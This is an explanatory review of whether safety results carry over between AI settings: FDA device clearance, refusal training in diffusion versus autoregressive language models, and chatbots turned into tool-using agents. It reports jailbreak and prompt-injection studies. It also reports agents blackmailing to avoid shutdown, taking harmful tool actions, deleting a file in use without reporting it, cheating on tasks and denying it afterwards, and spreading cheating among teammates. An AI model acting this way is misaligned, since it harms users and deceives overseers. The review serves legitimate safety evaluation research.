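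In FDA figures reported by Almarie and colleagues, AI devices that went through the equivalence route in 2024 took a median of 151 days, compared with 372 days for those that took the route for new types of device. The second group was more novel, so the difference isn't due to the procedure alone. A company without a predicate can still succeed. Innolitics describes an AI tool for examining children's ears that had no adequate predicate, took the slower route and succeeded on its first submission.

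In *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, Kim (2026) argues that substantial equivalence is incompatible with machine learning. The FDA designed its system for physical objects, then extended it to software and later to AI models, which are statistical and don't follow written instructions. Yet 96% of AI devices have reached the market through substantial equivalence. Kim suggests regulating medical AI more like drugs or creating a new FDA centre for it.

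Kim goes too far in describing the route as designed to eliminate safety and efficacy testing, because the FDA can ask for performance data, including clinical data. But the published evidence is often limited. Only 49 of the 168 summaries from 2024 reported both how often the device detects a condition and how often it correctly rules one out. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports those counts up to December 2025. Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have involved a device's AI. That is mildly reassuring, although a recall can happen only after someone notices a problem.

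The equivalence route has failed badly with physical devices. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, cites metal-on-metal hip implants, which harmed patients after reviewers failed to fully understand how new versions differed from earlier ones.

Kim's example of software reuse is closer to the problem with AI models. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s, and some of them died. Its maker had reused software from an earlier machine without fully checking whether it suited the new one. The earlier machine had hardware interlocks that could block an overdose when the software failed. The Therac-25 relied on software for that protection, so the earlier machine's safety record was poor evidence that the new one was safe.

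## Do safety results for autoregressive language models hold for diffusion language models?

Developers usually teach a chatbot to decline harmful requests by training it on many such requests paired with suitable refusals. Most research on this refusal training, and on how it fails, concerns autoregressive models. A developer can train a diffusion language model on the same examples, but the model won't necessarily write its refusal from the first word to the last. Whether the order matters depends on which part of an answer the training changes.

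### Why refusals often depend on the first few words

Suppose a model is trained to answer a harmful request with "I cannot help with that". Before this refusal training, the model (called the base model) would rarely open with those words. But it has been trained on enough text to predict how a sentence beginning "I cannot help" tends to continue. Refusal training therefore mainly has to change the opening.

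Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had described the result as shallow alignment, and Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, try to explain it. They call a base model autoregressively consistent on a set of texts if, for every text and every ε above zero, there is a position t_c after which the model is nearly certain of each next token:

p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) > 1 − ε, for all t > t_c

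Alignment is called shallow if the trained model closely matches the refusal examples at the first few positions but stays almost identical to the base model at later ones.

The link between the two definitions comes from how training adjusts the weights. In the standard method, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose the base model gives the opening "I" a probability of 2%, and gives "that" a probability of 99% after "I cannot help with". The push is then proportional to 0.98 for "I" and only 0.01 for "that". Lyu and colleagues prove more generally that, at the start of refusal training, the gradients at late positions are at most a constant times √(2ε). They extend the argument to a common method that trains a model to prefer one answer over another.

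Lyu and colleagues also measured these probabilities in two Llama models, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of answer, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but didn't come close to 1. They regard values around 0.5 as already high for ordinary prose, where several words would often fit, and say their data support only a weaker version of the assumption. At 0.5, the training signal is still half its maximum, so the measurements fit a signal that weakens after the opening instead of almost disappearing as it does in the theorem.

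The same consistency can also keep a harmful answer going. Lyu and colleagues found that an answer can turn harmful even after a long stretch of refusal, and that it then tends to stay harmful. They propose training models to return to a refusal from any point in an answer.

### Early words and early passes

Because a diffusion model can settle its opening words late, refusal training could protect the start of the answer, the early passes, or both.

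Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, looked for the words "sorry" and "can't" as LLaDA and Dream refused harmful requests. Both words appeared mostly within the first 8% of passes and the first 2–8% of positions. To separate time from place, the researchers put a short refusal into the blank answer before generation began, and varied its position. These are the shares of harmful requests that then got unsafe answers from the base models:

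| Base model | No refusal inserted | At the start | Halfway | Three-quarters through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA | 86% | 8% | 35% | 42% |
| Dream | 66% | 11% | 49% | 60% |

Inserting a refusal before the first pass helped wherever it was placed, but it helped far more at the start of the answer. For Dream, a refusal placed three-quarters of the way through the answer made little difference. Early choices could also push the safety-trained versions towards unsafe answers. Wang and colleagues call this sensitivity to the early passes "shallow-step alignment".

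Jeung and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the word probabilities of LLaDA's chat version with those of its base model on 150 harmful prompts. The probabilities differed a lot at first, then quickly became more alike, whether the software filled the blanks from left to right, by confidence or at random. So shallow alignment carries over to diffusion models in a modified form, and changing the order in which the blanks are filled doesn't fix it.

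Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, concluded instead that the middle of LLaDA's answers matters more for safety than the opening. However, they changed the wording of their intervention along with its position, while Wang and colleagues kept the wording fixed, so Wang and colleagues' later evidence on position is cleaner. Xie and colleagues also used otherwise identical procedures to train one version of LLaDA to favour refusals between the 20th and 60th tokens and another to favour them at the start. They report that the first version resisted attacks better. This result and Wang and colleagues' finding could both be true if the opening has more influence but ordinary training already protects it fairly well.

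Findings about LLaDA may also generalize poorly to diffusion models that write out of order. Xie and colleagues recorded which positions LLaDA filled on each of 32 passes and found that it mostly filled them from left to right. *Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) reports the same pattern in LLaDA but a much less sequential order in Dream.

### Safeguards designed for diffusion

Jeung and colleagues' method, A2D, trains a model to stop at any point where an answer is harmful. It blanks out a random share of the tokens in a harmful answer and trains the model to put an end-of-text marker in every blank. With safe answers, it trains the model to restore the missing tokens as usual. Because the share of blanks varies from almost none to nearly all, the model is trained to stop at every stage of generation.

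The researchers started from the chat versions of three diffusion models and gave each several kinds of further training. The table shows the average share of harmful answers across five tests, one with plain requests and four with adversarial ones. LLaDA-1.5 is a version of LLaDA that its developers had already trained further on preferences.

| Further training | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
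| None | 60.2% | 58.4% | 40.2% |
| Safe examples only | 59.3% | 60.1% | 59.2% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 51.5% | 49.6% | 36.4% |
| Preference training | 21.6% | 48.6% | 22.7% |
| A2D | 6.8% | 9.1% | 2.8% |

Within each column, every version started from the same weights, so differences in size or original training can't explain the results. But the further training used different data. Ordinary refusal training used only the harmful part of a dataset, A2D used both parts, and preference training used another dataset, so some of A2D's lead may come from its examples. Preference training also worked much better on LLaDA than on LLaDA-1.5, which shows that a result about a safeguard can fail to carry over even between two versions of one diffusion model.

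LLaDA lost little general ability with A2D. Its average on general benchmarks fell from 66.6 to 66.2, and its coding score rose. LLaDA answered every prompt in a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, but on 70 longer prompts of that kind it answered six fewer than it had before A2D.

Wang and colleagues tried a defence that needs no training. They had found that a refusal word was at some point the model's top candidate in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, but the software kept one in only 4.1% of them, compared with 98% of safe answers. Their method keeps a refusal word early if its probability stays high for three passes in a row. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, this lowered LLaDA's rate of unsafe answers from 28.75% to 23.25% and Dream's from 10% to 5.25%, with almost no change in their mathematics scores. The method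 has no direct equivalent in an ordinary autoregressive model, which doesn't revisit provisional guesses over several passes.

*The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) instead steers the model away from unsafe text during selected parts of denoising. On one set of prompts, this reduced unsafe continuations by LLaDA's base model from 38.6% to 29.4%, while an earlier method that steered throughout reduced them to 32.4%.

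### Are diffusion models harder to misuse?

*Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that diffusion itself gives some protection against attacks. One attack developed for autoregressive models succeeded on 16% of requests to LLaDA-1.5, a diffusion model, and about 50% of requests to Llama 3 8B, an autoregressive one. Several other attacks also succeeded less often on three diffusion models than on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

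Their explanation is that repeated refinement gradually removes unsafe content. They define D as the probability that the text at a given pass is unsafe, and assume that each pass multiplies D by some factor below 1. If the factor were 0.9 on each of 32 passes, D would shrink to about 3% of its starting value:

0.9³² ≈ 0.034

An 80% chance of an unsafe answer would then fall below 3%, assuming the multiplication is steady. He and colleagues observed D decline on LLaDA-1.5 under this attack, though they estimated D by checking for typical refusal phrases. The usual software doesn't change a word once it has kept it, so the corrections they saw presumably affected provisional guesses.

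The results show that some attacks designed for autoregressive models work less well on these particular diffusion models, but they can't establish that diffusion caused the difference. The Llama figure came from another paper, and although Llama 3 8B is about the same size as LLaDA-1.5, the two had different training data and safety training. GPT-4o's training also differed, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's size. In another kind of test, He and colleagues got unsafe answers from LLaDA to 86% of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion failed on five of the ten requests they tried.

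*TrustLDM* (Mo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built specifically for diffusion language models. Given only a harmful request, four open models produced harmful answers at most 3% of the time. Under the harshest fixed conditions, which exploit features of diffusion, the rates rose to between 58% and 93%. The rate for Mercury Edit 2, a commercial model, rose from 0% to 70% on one set of requests and 74% on another. The same models also leaked more private information and gave more biased predictions under such conditions.

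These figures show that a benchmark made for autoregressive models can give a diffusion model a low score while missing most of its failures. They don't show that diffusion is more dangerous, because Mo and colleagues didn't test autoregressive models, which also fail under attacks designed for them.

A model can also have a low failure rate because it writes badly. In some of Mo and colleagues' adversarial tests, harmful answers became rarer at 1,024 tokens because the text turned repetitive or meaningless. When Jeung and colleagues made Dream write from right to left, it seemed almost perfectly safe on two tests, but it was mostly producing end-of-text markers. Evaluators should therefore report text quality alongside safety scores.

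The scoring method also matters. When He and colleagues scored LLaDA's answers to plain HarmBench requests, a check for refusal phrases counted 53% of them as failures, while a model that evaluated the content counted 22%. Results can differ even more between laboratories. On one adversarial test that also uses HarmBench requests, LLaDA failed 82.1% of the time in Jeung and colleagues' experiment and 8.63% of the time in Wang and colleagues'. Jeung and colleagues let the models write 512 tokens because that length tended to produce high failure rates, but the settings differed in other ways too. Since one model's score can vary almost tenfold between papers, a threefold gap between two models tested in different papers is weak evidence about architecture.

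### Closer matches between the two architectures

Guo and Tan made a more careful comparison, although they measured invented facts rather than harmful answers. They asked models about 2,000 medicines and species that don't exist and counted how often each model treated the name as real. This is somewhat relevant to refusal because the right response is to decline to describe the medicine or species.

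Guo and Tan's best-matched pair is Qwen2.5 and Dream, since Dream's developers started from Qwen's weights. LLaDA and Llama 3 have similar networks and sizes but different training data. Guo and Tan also tested chat versions and two more converted models, Fast-dLLM v2 and LLaDA2.0-mini.

| Autoregressive and diffusion model | Version | Autoregressive: treated as real | Diffusion: treated as real |
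| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 and LLaDA | Base | 73.4% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5 and Dream | Base | 94.1% | 98.5% |
| Llama 3 and LLaDA | Chat | 96.3% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5 and Dream | Chat | 79.6% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5 and Fast-dLLM v2 | Chat | 79.6% | 78.6% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 and LLaDA2.0-mini | Chat | 80.2% | 39.3% |

The diffusion model did worse in both base pairs and better in all four chat pairs. Later training is a likelier explanation for the chat results than diffusion, but someone who tested only chat versions could conclude that diffusion makes models more careful. Dream's chat version often gave a stock refusal to discuss medicines, and LLaDA2.0-mini opened 564 of its 1,215 refusals with the same phrase. The base comparison is imperfect too, because converting Qwen into Dream changed its weights.

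Fast-dLLM v2 is especially informative because its developers converted it from a chat model that had already had safety training. The converted model treated invented names as real about as often as the original did, but it wrongly declined only 2.3% of questions about real topics, compared with 18.8% for the original. Conversion can evidently preserve one behavior and change another, so a developer can't assume that a converted model will still refuse harmful requests.

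A matched safety experiment could follow the design of *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, which trained one model of each type on the same 50 million tokens of simple stories. Researchers would then give both models identical refusal training and test each with the attacks that work best on it. They would have to decide when to stop the original training, because the autoregressive model overfits sooner and an equal number of steps may not be a fair match. Models trained on so little text also lack the knowledge to give dangerous answers, and repeating the experiment with large models would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to convert one safety-trained autoregressive model into a diffusion model and test it before and after.

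### What the models share internally

Earlier research on autoregressive models found that refusal depends largely on a single "direction", a pattern in the numbers a network computes as it reads a request. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) found such directions in diffusion models too. In one model, the same direction worked for both English and Chinese. But the direction from LLaDA, a diffusion model, didn't reliably work in Llama 3 8B, an autoregressive one, which the researchers take as a sign that architecture affects how a model represents safety rules.

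A direction copied straight from one network to another could fail for a simpler reason. Two networks trained separately can represent the same feature with different patterns of numbers, even if both are autoregressive.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, corrected for this by rotating one model's internal space to line up with another's. A detector of harmful requests that they had trained on a transformer then worked on a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running summary instead of using attention. State-space language models normally write one token at a time, so this didn't test diffusion. Repeating the experiment with LLaDA and Llama 3 would show whether Shnaidman and colleagues found a real difference or only mismatched coordinates.

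Detectors are more likely to carry over to a diffusion model that was converted from an autoregressive one. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) describes a conversion method that trains the diffusion model to keep its internal representations close to those of the original. If they stay close, a detector built for the original might need only a small adjustment. The developer would still have to test the detector on harmful and harmless requests, because the converted model's good scores on ordinary tasks wouldn't prove that the detector works.

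### Which test results carry over?

Evidence about a filter that reads finished text should carry over best. Wang and colleagues judged the answers of diffusion models with Llama Guard 3, a classifier that needs only the text. A provider should still check a sample by hand, because diffusion models make some unusual errors. Among the faulty answers Guo and Tan inspected, 60% of LLaDA's and 44% of Dream's contained leftover fragments or hollow phrases from unfinished denoising.

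Tests of an autoregressive model's knowledge are reasonable evidence about a diffusion model converted from it, since the conversion starts from the same weights. Qwen's base model answered about 9% of Guo and Tan's factual questions correctly, and Dream's answered about 6%. If an autoregressive model lacks some dangerous knowledge, the converted model probably lacks it too, unless the developer has added new training data. The inference is much weaker for two models trained separately, such as Llama 3 and LLaDA.

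Refusal rates on plain harmful requests carry over only roughly. The chat versions of diffusion models refuse most of them, as autoregressive chatbots do, but the rate depends on safety training, answer length and scoring method. In Mo and colleagues' tests, lengthening the answer from 256 to 1,024 tokens was enough to raise the average rate of harmful answers to plain requests from about 1% to 14%.

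Findings about resistance to attacks carry over least. An attack that fails on an autoregressive model may succeed on a diffusion model, and vice versa. A known weakness in one is still a good reason to test the other for a similar one, as the research on shallow alignment shows. A company that switches to diffusion should run its attack tests, whether for the EU code or its own purposes, at the answer lengths, filling orders and numbers of passes that its customers can use.

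## Do safety results for a chatbot hold when the same model acts as an agent?

A company can turn a chatbot into an agent by giving the model tools and running it in a loop. This changes what the model does, but its weights, architecture, knowledge and refusal training stay the same. If safety results carry over to any new use without new tests, they should carry over to this one.

### What changes when a model gets tools

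A chatbot's input is mostly what the user types. An agent's input also includes descriptions of its tools and whatever those tools return, such as web pages, emails and files. Any of these can contain instructions. An attacker with no access to the agent can plant a command on a page the agent will open. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A test that puts every harmful request in the user's message doesn't cover it.

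An agent also takes many steps, and small risks add up. If each step had a 1% chance of a harmful action, and the steps were independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in a 50-step task would be about 40%:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395

Real steps aren't independent, since one mistake can lead to another and an agent sometimes corrects itself.

An agent's actions can take effect before anyone reads its output. For example, it may send an email hours before anyone looks at the log.

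### How testers build and score an agent evaluation

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a harmless example from the AI safety company Gray Swan. An agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, which stores files so that programmers' computers don't have to rebuild everything. In one run, the agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

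To build a test like this, a developer creates a simulated cache and gives the agent tools to list and delete files and a task it can finish honestly. Software runs the agent until it stops and records every action in a log that researchers call the trajectory. A scoring program can then check how much space is free and whether any file in use was deleted. An agent that deleted the other team's file would pass the first check and fail the second. Because models draw tokens at random, testers run each scenario several times.

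Fixed rules work well for single tool calls. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 such rules for tools in finance, healthcare, education and law. One type of rule flags a call if a required approval field is empty or contains something like "skip_approval". The rules also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model.

Long trajectories are harder to check for cheating because nobody can list every possible shortcut in advance. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a language model review each trajectory, and treats the results as lower bounds on how much cheating occurs because the reviewer may miss some. Among other things, NIST, the American standards agency, looks for agents that solve a task with information they wouldn't have in the real setting.

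An agent may carry out three steps of a harmful plan and refuse the fourth, so refusal and harm need separate scores. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) therefore also measures the share of a plan's harmful steps that the agent executes. If the plan had four steps, all harmful, this agent would score 0.75 despite refusing the last one.

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared models on their own with the same models inside several scientific agents. Refusal rates rose in some cases and fell in others. A low attack success rate also doesn't mean that an agent refuses most harmful requests. An agent called DrugAgent refused only 8.7% of them, yet attacks on it succeeded 1.3% of the time. Most runs ended in neither a refusal nor a successful attack.

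### The same requests in chat and with tools

The 2024 benchmark AgentHarm paired harmful tasks with the tools an agent would need to carry them out. Another early test used a web-browsing agent built on GPT-4o. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) recount in *Mind the GAP* that the agent pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours after people reworded the requests, although the model refused the same requests in chat. The rewording may explain some of that difference.

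Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, left AgentHarm's requests as they were and changed the instructions around them. They tested eight open-weight models, first in ordinary conversation, then with tools in view but an instruction to answer in prose, and finally with an instruction to use the tools. These are the shares of harmful requests that each model refused:

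| Model | Chat | Tools in view | Told to use tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |

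Refusals fell in every model. Between 23% and 62% of the fall appeared as soon as the model was given tools, before anyone told it to use them. A system prompt that encouraged tool use without supplying any tools made little difference.

The chat scores are poor predictors of the last column. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B both refused about 94% of requests in conversation, but with tools Gemma refused 78% and Llama less than 10%. Model size is no better a predictor, because the refusal rate fell less for the larger Llama than for the smaller one, but more for the larger Qwen.

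Rodríguez and colleagues found that the models' internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests in both settings. When the models had tools, though, that activity had to indicate considerably more harm before they refused a request.

A language model judged the chat answers, while software searched the agent runs for calls to the harmful functions. This difference in scoring makes the rates less comparable, but it's unlikely to account for a fall of 84 points. Rodríguez and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could, so the results may not hold for agents that reason at length before acting.

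Gupta and colleagues measured how often a model that had refused a request in chat made an unsafe call on the matching request with tools. Across five models, this happened for 10% to 52% of the refused requests. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B each refused about three-quarters of the harmful requests in chat, but with tools, Qwen3-14B made unsafe calls on 52% of the requests it had refused and Llama-3.1-70B on 23%. Only the tool versions named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting.

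Command R had the lowest share, using a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. The system prompt also had a large effect. With a neutral prompt, Gemma 3 made unsafe calls on 25% of the requests it had refused in chat. A safety reminder lowered that share to 3%, and lowered Qwen3's from 63% to 39%.

Cartagena and Teixeira looked for runs in which a model refused a request in writing but also attempted a forbidden tool call. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had attempted such a call in 79% of the runs that ended with a written refusal. Some of these runs may be less serious than the figure suggests, because any attempt to open sensitive data usually counted as forbidden. A model that opened a file and then declined to share its contents would be counted the same way as one that did everything the user asked.

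With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models, mostly because it used no tools at all in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. These last figures are more relevant to a company whose product has to use tools.

### When chat results did predict agent behaviour

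Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, found a much closer match. They gave eleven models harmful requests with pictures, with and without tools for zooming in, labelling objects, reading text and running code on the picture. Every model refused less often with tools, by 5.7 percentage points on average, but their order barely changed. The rank correlation between the two sets of average scores is 0.95, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. For the eight models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested, the same calculation gives 0.24.

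The kind of tool probably explains part of this difference. Takehi and colleagues' tools only helped the model examine a picture, so any harm was still in the written answer, which the same judge scored both times. In the AgentHarm runs, the tool call was itself the harmful act.

The difficulty of the chat test also matters, because scores on a test that nearly every model passes are little help in predicting which models will fail a harder one. The failure rates of Takehi and colleagues' models already ranged from 14% to 66% without tools, while seven of the eight models in the other experiment refused at least 89% of requests in chat.

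The failure rate barely depended on what the tools returned. It was 34.2% with a fake zoom tool that returned the original picture and 34.0% with a working one. Repeating the user's request just before the final answer reduced failures, which suggests that the request had less influence when tool results came between it and the answer.

Agent tests can also disagree with each other. Wang and Han (2026) ran several agent-safety benchmarks in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, and three of them ranked the same 18 models differently. There seemed to be a trade-off between two of the benchmarks with seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 (+0.02). The correlations of 0.95 and 0.24 also come from small groups of models, so a different selection could bring them closer together.

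### Which safety training carried over to agents

In 2025, Anthropic reported tests that placed agents in fictional dilemmas where they could pursue a goal or avoid a shutdown by unethical means such as blackmail. Models from several companies sometimes used such means. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the Claude 4 models' failures mainly to gaps in their safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. That training had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat.

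Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of further training and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three such dilemmas:

| Further training | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the agent behaves well, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the agent also reasons about its values, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
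| The same, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Chats in which the model advises a user who faces a dilemma, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice chats involve no tools, and the user faces the difficult choice. Training on them still carried over to agents, with about a twenty-eighth of the data. The quality of the answers was essential. Claude had rewritten each draft answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

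The models in the bottom two rows have the same score, but they performed differently in a separate automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice chats did best there overall. A regulator who had only the dilemma scores couldn't tell these two models apart. To interpret a low score, an outsider needs to know whether the developer trained on something resembling the test.

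Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a commercial example. Anthropic trained it on dilemmas similar to the test, where its blackmail rate was close to zero. In unfamiliar situations, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models also differ in other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

Two other kinds of training also carried over. In one set of experiments, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another, researchers added tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations. The tools were never useful for the task, but behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster than it did without them. This fits the AgentHarm results. If the presence of tools alone weakens refusals, training a model to refuse when tools are present may help.

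Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values if they had first trained on different documents about intended behaviour. So safety examples that worked on one model may not have the same effect on another.

In one of Kutasov and colleagues' comparisons, models' answers in conversation did predict their actions. Among models trained on documents about the constitution, those that gave better answers to open-ended questions also did better in the blackmail test. However, these models differed mainly in the amount and mixture of that training, which could have improved both scores. The result is therefore weak evidence that what unrelated models write about their values predicts how they will behave.

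Asking a model about its past conduct seems less dependable. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that five leading models took banned shortcuts in UK AISI's cybersecurity tests. When testers later asked the models whether they had cheated, they said the shortcuts were wrong less than half the time.

Kutasov and colleagues worked with one developer's models, and they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Anthropic had made progress on the original test, but a later study on its Alignment Science Blog found other failures in simulated deployments, such as agents altering records.

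### How much do agents of the same class differ?

Unlike the failures in AgentHarm, cheating does not start with a harmful request. The agent gets an ordinary task and takes a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. Testing whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests therefore does not measure whether an agent will cheat.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. These are some of the results, including several that Faisal reports:

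| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

These models are presumably all autoregressive, so a buyer who knew only that an agent was autoregressive could expect it to cheat in anywhere from 0.8% to 62.8% of runs. A diffusion model that cheated in 10% of runs would fall well inside that range, and the buyer could not infer the effect of diffusion from its score.

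The developer's name is more informative, since OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. But it's still a rough guide, because models from the same developer can differ widely. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5. A customer who tested last year's model and bought this year's could overestimate or underestimate how often the new one cheats.

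Small differences between models mean little because the estimates are imprecise. For example, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The gap between 8.0% and 62.8% is far too large for imprecision to explain. The percentages also depend on the scenarios, so a company shouldn't expect the same rates in its own work.

The tracker also has scores for conversational attacks, in which someone tries to talk a model into helping with chemical or biological weapons. The three models in the table whose scores appear side by side on its front page rank in the same order as they do for cheating. Attempts at chemical misuse succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% against GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. That favours the view that chat results predict agent behaviour, but three models could easily fall into the same order by chance. The ranking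 changes for indirect prompt injection, where Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest. A buyer might reasonably choose one model for an agent that will read strangers' emails and another for an agent that will tidy a build cache.

Even when a test uses the right model and the right task, its results may not hold if the agent was tested alone and later works in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six leading models, with 20,111 agents in all. Most agents that rarely cheated alone did cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat, so testing them alone would have given little warning. When the shared record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32%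 of those that had seen none. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest.
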